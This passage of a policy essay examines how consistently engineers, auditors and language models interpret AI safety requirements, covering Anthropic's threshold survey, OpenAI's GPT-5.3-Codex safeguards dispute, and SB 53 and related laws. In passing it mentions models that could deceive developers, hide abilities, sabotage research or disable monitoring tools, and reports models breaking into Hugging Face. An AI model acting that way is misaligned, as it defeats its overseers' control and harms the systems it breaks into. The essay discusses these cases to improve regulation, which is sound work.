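Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". After following up, Anthropic said they had been forecasting a different threshold or had since become more pessimistic about the model.

An employee who was forecasting a different threshold had misread the requirement, or at least the survey question, while one who became more pessimistic had read the words correctly and changed their mind about the facts. It would help the drafters to know how many people are in each group, because only the misreadings are a reason to rewrite the threshold.

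METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised the survey, objecting among other things that Anthropic had followed up selectively. Suppose three of the 11 employees who said "unlikely" had also been thinking of a different threshold, such as the harder one of replacing a senior researcher. If nobody asks them, their mistakes stay in the results, while mistakes in the other direction get corrected. Even an honest follow-up would then push the total towards "unlikely". Asking all 16 the same follow-up questions would avoid this.

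The follow-up changed the result substantially. If the 16 were a random sample of qualified staff, five dissenting answers would mean that between 14% and 56% of such staff had doubts, by the Wilson method. With no dissenting answers, the range is 0% to 19%, so almost one in five could still think that the model had crossed the threshold. METR also criticised the sample size.

Another objection was that the lowest answer on the scale covered every probability under 50%. An employee who saw a 2% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher had to give the same answer as one who saw a 45% chance. The estimates behind sixteen such answers could average almost 50%, which would be a poor basis for ruling anything out. Asking for a number from 0 to 100 would have taken no extra effort. METR also objected to the question's framing.

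The system card contains another sign that employees read the threshold differently. Some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, and Anthropic itself considered it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolding were close to the threshold. In one automated test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance compared with the standard one. Two employees could therefore agree about what the model does with today's tools and what it would do with better ones, but still give different verdicts because they assumed different amounts of improvement, which the term "near-future" leaves unclear.

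Anthropic also explained in the card that the threshold is "very high". A model that can do most of a junior researcher's short tasks does not meet it, because the job also requires dependable work over long periods. This is a reasonable reading of "fully automate", but Anthropic published it when the model was already passing most of the tests for short tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether everyone at the company had always read the threshold that way.

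A better survey would ask employees separately how they interpret the threshold and what they think Opus 4.6 can do. Each employee could judge whether a few invented models meet the threshold, then estimate how closely Opus 4.6 resembles each of them. One invented model might do every task of up to a day but lose track of month-long projects. The drafters would judge the same models before testing began. Comparing their judgments with the employees' would show who had misread the threshold, without follow-up questions.

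The survey mattered less for safety than it might have, because Anthropic had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6. Each report would meet the standard required above the threshold. Anthropic made this promise to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments", and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Applying at least some of the safeguards early is a sensible response when a company can't get consistent readings of a threshold.

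The replacement test in version 3.4 concerns Anthropic's entire research staff instead of one junior employee. It also includes a cost limit, which removes one source of disagreement. But it still doesn't specify how much scaffolding an evaluator should assume, so some of the employees who disagreed in February could disagree again.

### Grading whole frameworks

Other projects compare entire frameworks instead of single thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which elements appear in each of 12 developers' policies. All 12 have provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, nine state how often the developer will evaluate its models, and eight have conditions for halting development. Seven cover capability elicitation, which means trying during testing to draw out everything a model can do.

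A list like this is good for finding gaps, but two policies can contain the same element and require very different things. METR counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the eight developers with conditions for halting. In the versions compared here, OpenAI commits to halting development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind requires adequate security for further development, but applies its other safeguards only to release and high-risk internal use. Anthropic states that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not oblige it to. Two coders could easily disagree about which of these counts as a condition for halting.

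Researchers should report agreement on each element separately, as with clear and borderline vignettes. All 12 policies have an update procedure, and easy agreement about that element could hide disagreements about halting in a combined score.

Grades involve more judgement. In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric for grading AI safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. They suggested applying it through surveys, audits or Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts give their grades, see a summary of everyone else's and then grade again. The second round usually brings the grades closer together, so only the first shows how consistently people read the frameworks and the rubric.

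The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had a panel of experts grade AI companies for the 2025 editions of its AI Safety Index and averaged the grades. An average can hide disagreement between reviewers. If an A is worth four points and an F none, a company with four Cs gets the same average as one with two As and two Fs. The spread of grades on each criterion would show where the reviewers disagreed, and their written reasons would help show whether they had read a company's framework differently or had different ideas of what a good one contains.

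## Finding the cause of disagreement and rewriting the requirement

To decide what to change, drafters need to know why readers disagree as well as how much. The best place to look for the cause is the reasons readers write beside their verdicts.

### Five causes of disagreement

Suppose engineers disagree about whether the tuberculosis software achieves "an appropriate level of robustness". The table lists five possible causes, with invented comments.

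| Cause | Pattern in the verdicts | Typical comment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word has two meanings | The same readers split the same way on every case of one kind | "Altered images are a security matter" | A definition |
| The case is borderline | Readers agree on extreme cases and scatter in between | "Missing 15 in 100 seems slightly too many" | Worked examples or a numerical limit |
| A fact is missing | The split shrinks once researchers supply the fact | "A doctor would surely catch these" | A worked example that states what to assume |
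| Two provisions conflict | Readers cite different provisions | "Fixing this would make it less accurate elsewhere" | A rule of interpretation that sets the priority |
| One reader is harsh | One person gives lower verdicts on nearly every case | "I never pass software that misses patients" | Training |

Two provisions can conflict even if each is clear alone. Suppose retraining the software on darker images would raise its detection rate on those images from 70% to 90%, but lower the rate at the original hospital from 95% to 91%. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both accuracy and robustness but does not rank them, so two engineers could understand every word and still disagree about whether to retrain.

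Engineers' stated reasons can mislead, because people sometimes decide by instinct and justify the decision afterwards. Researchers can test a suspected cause of disagreement by giving a random half of a new group a fix for it. For example, if the comments suggest that "robustness" has two meanings, half the new engineers get a one-sentence definition. If the engineers with the definition still disagree about altered images, something else is causing the disagreement.

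### How well people classify unclear wording

Sorting the comments also takes judgement. In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014) divided unclear wording into six types and tested them on an American regulation about electronic health records. They count vagueness and missing detail as kinds of ambiguity.

| Type | Example from the regulation |
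|---|---|
| Lexical (a word has several meanings) | In "time of inactivity", "time" could mean a duration or a time of day |
| Syntactic (the grammar allows several readings) | In "electronically record, modify, and retrieve", the adverb could apply to one verb or all three |
| Semantic (the sentence has several meanings in context) | Software must "compare" medication lists, perhaps for cost, length or drug interactions |
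| Vagueness (there are borderline cases) | A shared identifier may or may not be enough to "link" two records |
| Incompleteness (needed detail is missing) | "Certain users" can adjust warnings, but nothing identifies them |
| Referential (it is unclear what a phrase refers to) | Software must handle every objective with a "percentage-based measure", with no list of them |

Seventeen graduate students from a course on privacy had 50 minutes to mark up 104 lines of the regulation. Nine were mainly interested in building technology, and the researchers called the other eight policy analysts. The students found an average of 33 ambiguities each, and only 2.5% fell outside the six types. The students also found some that the researchers had missed, including the second meaning of "time".

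The students agreed much less about where the problems were. The intraclass correlation was 0.316 for the number of ambiguities of each type. Kappa was 0.04 for whether a paragraph was unambiguous and 0.005, no better than chance, for whether engineers should be able to build software that complies with it. Policy analysts found 4.4 times as many lexical ambiguities as technologists did, while technologists found 1.8 times as many cases of incompleteness. If only engineers sort the comments, they may therefore report too much missing detail and too few words with two meanings.

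Massey and colleagues argue that no expert can prove a reader wrong about whether a statement is ambiguous. That is fair if the question is whether the wording confused that reader, but drafters mainly need to know whether the wording leads readers to different verdicts, which they can test. The six types of ambiguity are a useful checklist of possible causes, but with agreement this low, one person's classification is weak grounds for rewriting a law.

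### Telling judges how to interpret a rule

He et al. tested two ways to reduce disagreement, rewriting the rules and giving instructions on how to interpret them, with language models as the readers. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude. Five open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google then judged whether chatbot responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

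The models lacked consensus in 94% of conversations on a rule about recognising a right to equality, and in 86% on the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe and gets one. A literal reader could fail the response under the second rule because a recipe indicates no such desire, while a looser reader could pass it because nothing in the recipe suggests any other desire.

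The researchers took the five most disputed rules and gave the models one of 12 instructions adapted from the principles that American courts use. One instruction was to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. Another was to do what best served the rule's purpose, and a third was to treat any list in the rule as complete. They measured disagreement on 5,000 conversations by entropy, which is 0.72 bits for a 4–1 split among five judges and 0.97 bits for a 3–2 split.

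| Rule | No instruction | Average of the 12 instructions | Most effective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Across the five rules, an average instruction reduced entropy by about 14%, and the best one for each rule reduced it by 29%. No instruction was best for every rule. For the rule on human control, the instruction to treat lists as complete worked best, while the instruction to read the rule by its purpose raised entropy slightly, to 0.66. Even with the best instruction, the judges disagreed a good deal.

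Drafters should also pick the instruction whose verdicts match their own answer key, even if another instruction makes judges agree more. The literal and purposive instructions each reduced disagreement on four of the five rules by more than the margin of error or close to it, yet they often lead to opposite verdicts on the same response.

### Rewriting the rule

For the second remedy, He and colleagues had a small language model rewrite five rules. A single larger model judged the rewrites, applying each of the 12 instructions in turn to simulate 12 readers. The researchers produced the rewrites in two ways. In the first, they gave the rewriting model three conversations that had divided the readers and had it generate ten new versions per round. They kept the version with the least disagreement and repeated the process until it stopped helping. In the second, they trained the rewriting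 model with a reward weighted 80% for agreement and 20% for staying close to the original text.

The table shows the rewrites the researchers selected, tested on 5,000 conversations that had played no part in producing them.

| Original duty | Rewritten duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture | Not promote or condone torture | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy and similar rights | Not infringe those rights | 0.345 | 0.096 |
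| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These reductions are much larger than those from the instructions, but the two experiments used different rules and different readers. Two of the rewritten rules, on torture and on freedom of thought, were among those on which the five models had disagreed least. The five models had disagreed most about the equality rule, but one model's verdicts under that rule hardly varied when its instructions changed. The experiment therefore shows that rewriting can make one model's verdicts less sensitive to instructions, but not that it makes different models agree.

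Some of the gain also came from changing what the rule required. A neutral description of torture could break the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it would comply with the rewrite. Seven people scored each rewrite from −1 (meaning substantially changed) to 1 (meaning preserved). Most thought this one had not substantially changed the meaning, but its average score was only 0.43.

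Without the penalty for large edits, the method produced worse changes, such as turning the duty to minimise long-term risks for humanity into a duty to include an "original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. Entropy can also be low because nearly every response passes a rule, or because nearly every response fails it. The method doesn't guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and they recommend human review at the end.

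### Language models as stand-in readers

A drafter can have ten models judge a hundred vignettes in an afternoon, before recruiting any engineers. This is worthwhile only if the models tend to misinterpret the same wording that people do.

The best evidence that they do comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). The three researchers and 13 models separately classified 100 texts for each of 14 political science studies, deciding, for example, whether a text was about taxes. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.61. Every model except the oldest had an alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the same tasks, the models also disagreed more about the texts that divided the researchers. Disagreement among the models, on a scale from 0 to 0.5, averaged 0.250 on those texts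 and 0.075 on texts where all three researchers agreed.

In a task closer to checking compliance, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked people and a model whether AI responses violated items in a rubric. Kappa was 0.71 between the model and the people, and 0.76 between pairs of people.

Other comparisons are less encouraging. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), three models labelled administrative texts "research", "not research" or "unclear", and their majority label differed from the human reference label on 41% of the texts. In many of these cases, the models' label was "unclear" and the human label was "not research". A drafter who relied on those models would have rewritten some passages that people found clear.

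The opposite mistake is also possible, because models can agree with one another more than people do. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that models ranked as most important with highlights that people had made for their own purposes on a platform run by the researchers' company. In a typical document, where each reader or model picked 14 of 70 sentences, two people shared about four choices and two leading models shared about nine. After the researchers corrected for sentence position and length, the models agreed with one another five times as much as the people did, or three times as much when the researchers trimmed the models' choices in the same way as the people's. None of the 18 models agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with one another.

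The gap may be smaller for a legal requirement, because picking important sentences has no right answer and only the models had instructions. But newer models agreed with one another more than older ones did, so a panel of the latest models may be a poor guide to how much engineers will disagree. The models may also share the engineers' misreading of "robustness" if both learned the word from the same machine-learning papers.

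*Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that models' judgements of ordinary meaning changed with the phrasing of the question, and that some models matched people's judgements only under some phrasings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) criticises the assumption that there is one correct answer, which the American judge Kevin Newsom implicitly made when he used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping". When asking models about a requirement, a drafter should therefore vary the question's wording and let them answer "left open", as engineers can.

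Narrow questions seem to work better than broad ones. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), the majority of people and the majority of models agreed on 54 of 55 comparisons of specific attributes of AI responses, but on only 13 of 22 overall verdicts. Most of the cases were chosen because they were contested. People also agreed with each other more about attributes than about overall verdicts. On advice about choosing a stand mixer, they agreed completely about the attributes, but their agreement score on the overall verdict was only 0.40. Asking "Does this requirement cover altered images?" separately from "Does the software comply?" would help show whether readers disagree about the scope of a requirement or about how to weigh the facts.

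Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first review a random sample of texts and then concentrate on those on which the models disagree. For a safety requirement, engineers should also judge a random selection of the vignettes on which the models agreed, because otherwise nobody would discover a misreading that all the models share. Neither these comparisons nor AIReg-Bench had engineers read an AI safety requirement or used verdicts from its drafters.

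### Training assessors: a trial with food inspectors

When assessors disagree because some are harsher than others, a new definition may not help much. The best evidence on training assessors comes from restaurant inspections in King County, which includes Seattle. Two inspectors there watched the same restaurant prepare Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether it was a violation.

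In 2014 the county and Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, began a randomised trial of peer review. They randomly assigned half the inspection staff to spend one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a colleague. Each pair took turns leading the inspection, scored violations separately and then compared notes. The group also met weekly to discuss the health code, and the organisers used the results to design training on the most confusing violations. The other half worked as before.

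*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that pairs of food inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed in nearly 60% of inspections. This happened even when both inspectors agreed about the food risks, so at least some of the disagreement was about how to apply the code. The 60% figure counts whole inspections, each covering many items, so inspectors disagreed less often about any single item.

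Peer review led inspectors to detect 17–19% more violations. The increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, which made the group more consistent. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the programme worked, but the programme combined joint visits, meetings and training, so the trial can't show which mattered most.

The trial also had no set of correct verdicts to check the inspectors' against. Many of the extra violations were probably real, since inspectors reported learning practical skills such as asking managers to take apart a meat slicer that looked clean from outside. But a group can become more consistent by adopting the habits of its strictest members. A similar programme for AI auditors should compare their verdicts with the drafters' before and after training.

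Ho and Elias report that inspectors still varied substantially after the training, and the county made peer review a regular practice. When the county later began displaying ratings at restaurants, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but independent observers found no matching improvement in food handling. Assessors who agree in training may become more lenient once a bad verdict has public consequences.

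### What a precise rewrite gains and loses

A numerical limit seems to be the obvious cure for a word like "appropriate". Here is a possible rewrite of the robustness requirement for one kind of product:

> Software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays achieves an appropriate level of robustness if it detects at least 90% of confirmed cases at each of three hospitals that supplied none of its training images. Paragraph 5 covers images that someone has altered to make the software fail.

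Suppose ten engineers judge five cases under the old wording, and ten others judge the same cases under the new wording, which they apply perfectly. The table shows how many engineers' judgments match the drafters'. The results for the old wording are invented. The detection figures are for the three new hospitals.

| Case | Drafters' verdict | Matches, old wording | Matches, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
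| Detects 94 of 100 at all three | Pass | 10 | 10 |
| Detects 70 at one of them | Fail | 9 | 10 |
| Detects 94 at all three, but 40 on images an attacker altered | Pass | 3 | 10 |
| Detects 88 at one, but a doctor examines every image | Pass | 6 | 0 |
| Detects 94 at all three, but wrongly flags 60 of 100 healthy patients at one | Fail | 8 | 0 |

Agreement between pairs of engineers rises from 69% to 100%, but match with intent falls from 72% to 60%. The sentence about altered images works as the drafters wanted because it settles which of two meanings applies. The number causes both new errors. It doesn't account for the doctor, whose involvement makes a slightly weaker result acceptable, or for false alarms. Because false alarms aren't counted, a developer could raise detection by making the software flag far more patients, without improving it.

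The drafters could count the doctor's check as part of the system and limit false alarms to 20 of every 100 healthy patients. These changes would probably fix both cases, but a developer could still choose three hospitals with the same model of X-ray machine, or employ doctors who accept whatever the software reports. Each change also makes the requirement longer and adds another phrase for readers to interpret.

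Nakamura and colleagues describe the same trade-off in research that classifies texts. Anyone can reliably count how often a keyword appears, but the count may have little to do with the concept the researcher wants to measure.

When a requirement sets a numerical limit, the verdict can also depend on chance. Suppose the software's true detection rate is 92% at each of the three hospitals, which is above the limit. If an assessor tests it on 100 confirmed cases at each hospital, there is about a 44% chance that it will fall below the limit at one or more of them. With 1,000 cases at each hospital, that chance falls to about 3%. Two assessors who read the new wording identically could therefore reach different verdicts unless it also specifies how many cases to test.

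Even numeric ranges can be unclear at their boundaries. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes requirements for a dialysis machine that set one air-detection threshold for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another for "200 to 400 mL/min", so an engineer has to guess which applies at exactly 200 mL/min.

Limits go out of date as well. A required detection rate of 90% may be demanding today but too lax in five years if ordinary products reach 98%. Anthropic's benchmark tasks had also become outdated by the time it tested Claude Opus 4.6.

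These drawbacks are a good argument against putting the number in the AI Act, which covers many products and is slow to amend, but a weaker one against putting it in a technical standard that covers one product and has a review date. The law could keep the word "appropriate", and assessors could presume that software within the limits complies unless there is evidence of a problem the limits miss, such as many false alarms. Engineers would disagree somewhat more than under a fixed rule, because they would have to judge what counts as evidence of a problem. The extra disagreement seems worth accepting for medical software, where a wrong verdict could harm patients even if every engineer agreed on it.

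### Testing the rewrite on new cases

A rewrite that works on the cases that prompted it may not work on others. Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions for one task, which raised alpha among the three people from about 0.27 to 0.64. But the three had written the new instructions themselves and applied them to the same texts as before, so part of the improvement may have come from remembering difficult texts or from ideas they had come to share. Two small models did worse with the new, more detailed instructions, which suggests that extra detail can make instructions harder to apply.

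The dialysis study has a related weakness. Its software had a language model translate each of 64 requirements into formal logic five times, and flagged 12 requirements because their translations differed. After it rewrote the unclear ones, it flagged none. The same system found the unclear requirements, rewrote them and checked the result, so the test shows that the system now translates the requirements consistently, but not that an engineer would interpret them consistently.

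Drafters can avoid both problems by holding back half of their vignettes. Of 24 vignettes, for example, researchers use 12 to find the causes of disagreement and keep 12 for the test. The researchers then recruit engineers who took no part in the first round and randomly assign each one the old or new wording. They would need about 80 engineers for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in matches from 60% to 80% on a single case. The held-back cases should include some that readers already judged correctly, because a new definition can cause confusion where there was none.

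The drafters should judge all 24 vignettes before anyone proposes a rewrite. A drafter who has just agreed to a limit of 90 will probably fail software that detects 88, even with a doctor checking every image, because the new text requires 90. If that verdict goes into the answer key, the rewrite will appear to match the drafters' intent perfectly.

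## How disagreement limits enforcement

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the safety report for a new coding model, and used it to explain what one of its own requirements was supposed to mean. This requirement, in the company's Preparedness Framework, calls for extra safeguards when a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity. According to the system card, a model at that level "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

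According to Fortune, the framework's safeguards include protection against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model might deceive its developers, hide its abilities or sabotage their research. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, said that OpenAI broke its own rule by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards.

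In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it needed the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The two readings differ only for a model with High cyber capability but without long-range autonomy, which is how OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex.

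OpenAI conceded in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every High model needed the safeguards. Some critics thought the wording was clear, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

Whether OpenAI had complied depended on which reading applied, because the company acknowledged that its existing precautions would be inadequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. It was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact.

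Even under OpenAI's interpretation, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company had no robust test for this and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. Yet the system card reports that the model showed "improved long-horizon autonomy" in hacking exercises, and that a US government institute observed it still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis.

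OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently for the two conditions. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule High out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If the framework had required OpenAI to rule out both, the model would probably have needed the safeguards under either reading.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer use its February explanation. This is fair for the later models, but it doesn't settle what the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the February dispute, and the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny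 an investigation.

### When the company is also the drafter

The Attorney General's role comes from SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026. It applies to large AI developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can penalise a company for breaking its own rules.

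It isn't always clear which document the law makes binding. In February the Midas Project said that SB 53 had made OpenAI's commitments legally binding, but in July Fortune called the company's Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment. Companies can also publish a separate document for the law, as Anthropic did shortly before SB 53 took effect, and being liable for what they write gives them a reason to write less. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article about the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher describes Anthropic's legal document as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

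SB 53 forbids a large developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exemption. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI might avoid a penalty for saying that it had complied, but could still face one for the missing safeguards.

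Under contract law, courts can read ambiguous terms against the party that wrote them. Whether a court would extend that rule to safety frameworks is untested. Extending it would make sense because the company, unlike the public, could have asked its drafters what they meant before releasing the model. The company could also have changed the text, since SB 53 allows a developer to modify its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

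Google has had a similar dispute to OpenAI's. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had done further safety evaluations. Few readers would deny that the increase was material, so the dispute was mostly about which model Google had updated and what it had tested.

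### How unclear a law can be

A company facing a penalty can argue that the requirement was too unclear to enforce. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". The Court objected that people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning".

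Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a licensing rule for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that a business can be expected to read the law before acting and can often ask the authorities what a rule means. It also reasoned that a civil penalty does less damage than a criminal one. SB 53 imposes civil penalties on some of the richest companies in the world, so a court is unlikely to strike it down just because engineers disagree about a few words.

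The test becomes stricter when an unclear law might discourage protected speech. xAI has argued that another California law on disclosing training data violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, as Sokhansanj explains in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. A company could try a similar argument against the duty to publish a safety framework.

A court can cancel a penalty even when it accepts the regulator's interpretation of the rule. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court reviewed a $25,000 fine against the company for how it had processed a chemical solvent before burning it. The court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of its own rules but cancelled the fine because the company could not have known that interpretation from the text. Different parts of the agency had disagreed about what the rules meant, which helped the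 company's case.

EU law has a comparable principle, legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear enough for people to foresee their consequences but allows general wording. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations objected to an EU directive that penalised pollution caused by "serious negligence", but the Court of Justice held that the phrase was clear enough. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *Cantoni v. France* (1996), which concerned a supermarket manager convicted of illegally selling medicinal products. The court expected professionals to take legal advice about the risks of their work.

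"Appropriate robustness" would probably survive a challenge of this kind. But a provider that breaches the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A court could uphold Article 15 and still decide that a provider had no fair warning that it would be read in a particular way.

### Who could use the measurements

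Courts have sometimes treated disagreement as evidence of vagueness. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people whose earlier crimes had involved a "serious potential risk" of injury. The Court was less troubled by lower courts' disagreements over particular crimes than by "pervasive disagreement about the nature of the inquiry". In a vignette study, disagreement among engineers about a borderline case would therefore be weaker evidence of vagueness than disagreement about which facts to consider.

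A survey could also help show whether a company's interpretation was reasonable. Suppose a researcher gives OpenAI's framework, as it stood before the system card came out, to 20 engineers from other companies and describes a model with High cyber capability and no long-range autonomy. If 18 of them say the framework requires misalignment safeguards, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar engineers who would say so runs from about 70% to 97%. That would support the Midas Project's claim about what the published text conveyed. If only nine said so, OpenAI could more easily argue that it had made a reasonable statement in good faith.

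The survey would not show what OpenAI's drafters had intended. An answer key dated before the dispute could show that the company had not invented the condition about autonomy to excuse a release. But if the key was private and 18 of 20 outsiders read the text differently, the company would have proved that it was sincere but also that its published promise was misleading.

Judges decide what a law means by legal argument and wouldn't simply adopt the majority's answer in a survey. They also have good reason to distrust a survey that one side paid for after the dispute began, since a company could run several and publish the most favorable one. The evidence would be more persuasive if a neutral researcher chose the cases in advance and reported every result.

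A regulator can use the same kind of evidence. If 95% of engineers read a requirement as the regulator does, a company will struggle to claim that it had no notice. Testing the regulator's own staff is riskier, because the *General Electric* decision suggests that a company could use disagreement among them to escape a fine, so the regulator might prefer not to measure it. The regulator could remove most of that risk by testing its staff before the law takes effect and publishing guidance on the cases that divided them.

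### Wrong accusations and missed breaches

Disagreement also affects cases that never reach a court. Suppose an assessor checks 1,000 provisions across many companies, and the companies have breached 100 of them. The assessor flags 70% of the breaches and, by mistake, 10% of the other 900 provisions. That produces 70 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so more than half of the 160 accusations are false.

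The regulator could ask two assessors to judge each provision separately. If their errors are independent, both will flag 49 of the breaches (0.7 × 0.7 × 100) and 9 of the compliant provisions (0.1 × 0.1 × 900). The table compares four ways of using their verdicts.

| Rule for accusing a company | Accusations | Wrong accusations | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor flags the provision | 160 | 90 | 30 |
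| Both assessors flag it | 58 | 9 | 51 |
| Either assessor flags it | 262 | 171 | 9 |
| Both flag it, or a third person settles a split | 100 | 9 | 9 |

Requiring both assessors to agree removes 81 of the 90 wrong accusations, but the regulator then misses 51 breaches instead of 30. A finding by either assessor is enough for choosing which companies to investigate, but deciding whom to fine calls for a stricter rule. The last row gives the best result, but it assumes that the third person always decides correctly, and that person has to review all 204 provisions on which the assessors disagree.

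These two assessors agree on about 80% of provisions, but their kappa is just 0.24.

The most doubtful assumption is that the assessors' errors are independent. Suppose 60 of each assessor's 90 wrong flags come from a misreading of "robustness" that both share, and the other 30 are individual slips. Both assessors will make all 60 shared errors and, by coincidence, about one of the same individual slips. Of the 110 provisions that both flag, 61 are then compliant, so 55% of the accusations are still wrong and adding the second assessor has hardly helped.

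The results also depend on how common breaches are. If only 20 of the 1,000 provisions were in breach, one assessor would make 98 wrong accusations and 14 correct ones. If two assessors had to agree, they would make about 20 accusations, and about half of those would be wrong.

### The laws as they stand

SB 53 is hard to test with this arithmetic because each company's framework is different and most produce few cases. But only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, so a single office decides which readings to pursue. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and notes that OpenAI was valued at $730 billion.

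The law's reporting duties are also open to interpretation. Developers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One kind of reportable incident involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Two safety engineers could watch the same model disable a monitoring tool and disagree about whether the increase in risk was material, and the one who thought it was not would not treat the incident as reportable.

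New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company covered by both laws will have to decide within three days whether to report an event in New York, even if California gives it more time. Giving engineers at different companies vignettes about borderline incidents would be an inexpensive way to find out whether they would report the same events.

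Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). That leaves about a year to give several prospective auditors the same file and compare their verdicts. If the auditors check each company against its own framework, a vague framework will be easier to satisfy and harder to audit consistently.

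California is also preparing for AI audits. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the registry must exist by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers. The registry's standards deal with auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Auditors could meet these standards and still interpret the same requirement differently, so the state could usefully require applicants to judge a common set of cases.

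In November the state went further with recommendations that are not yet law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Common standards would let researchers test one text on engineers from every company. The state would also have to find wording that suits many different systems, as the AI Act's drafters did.

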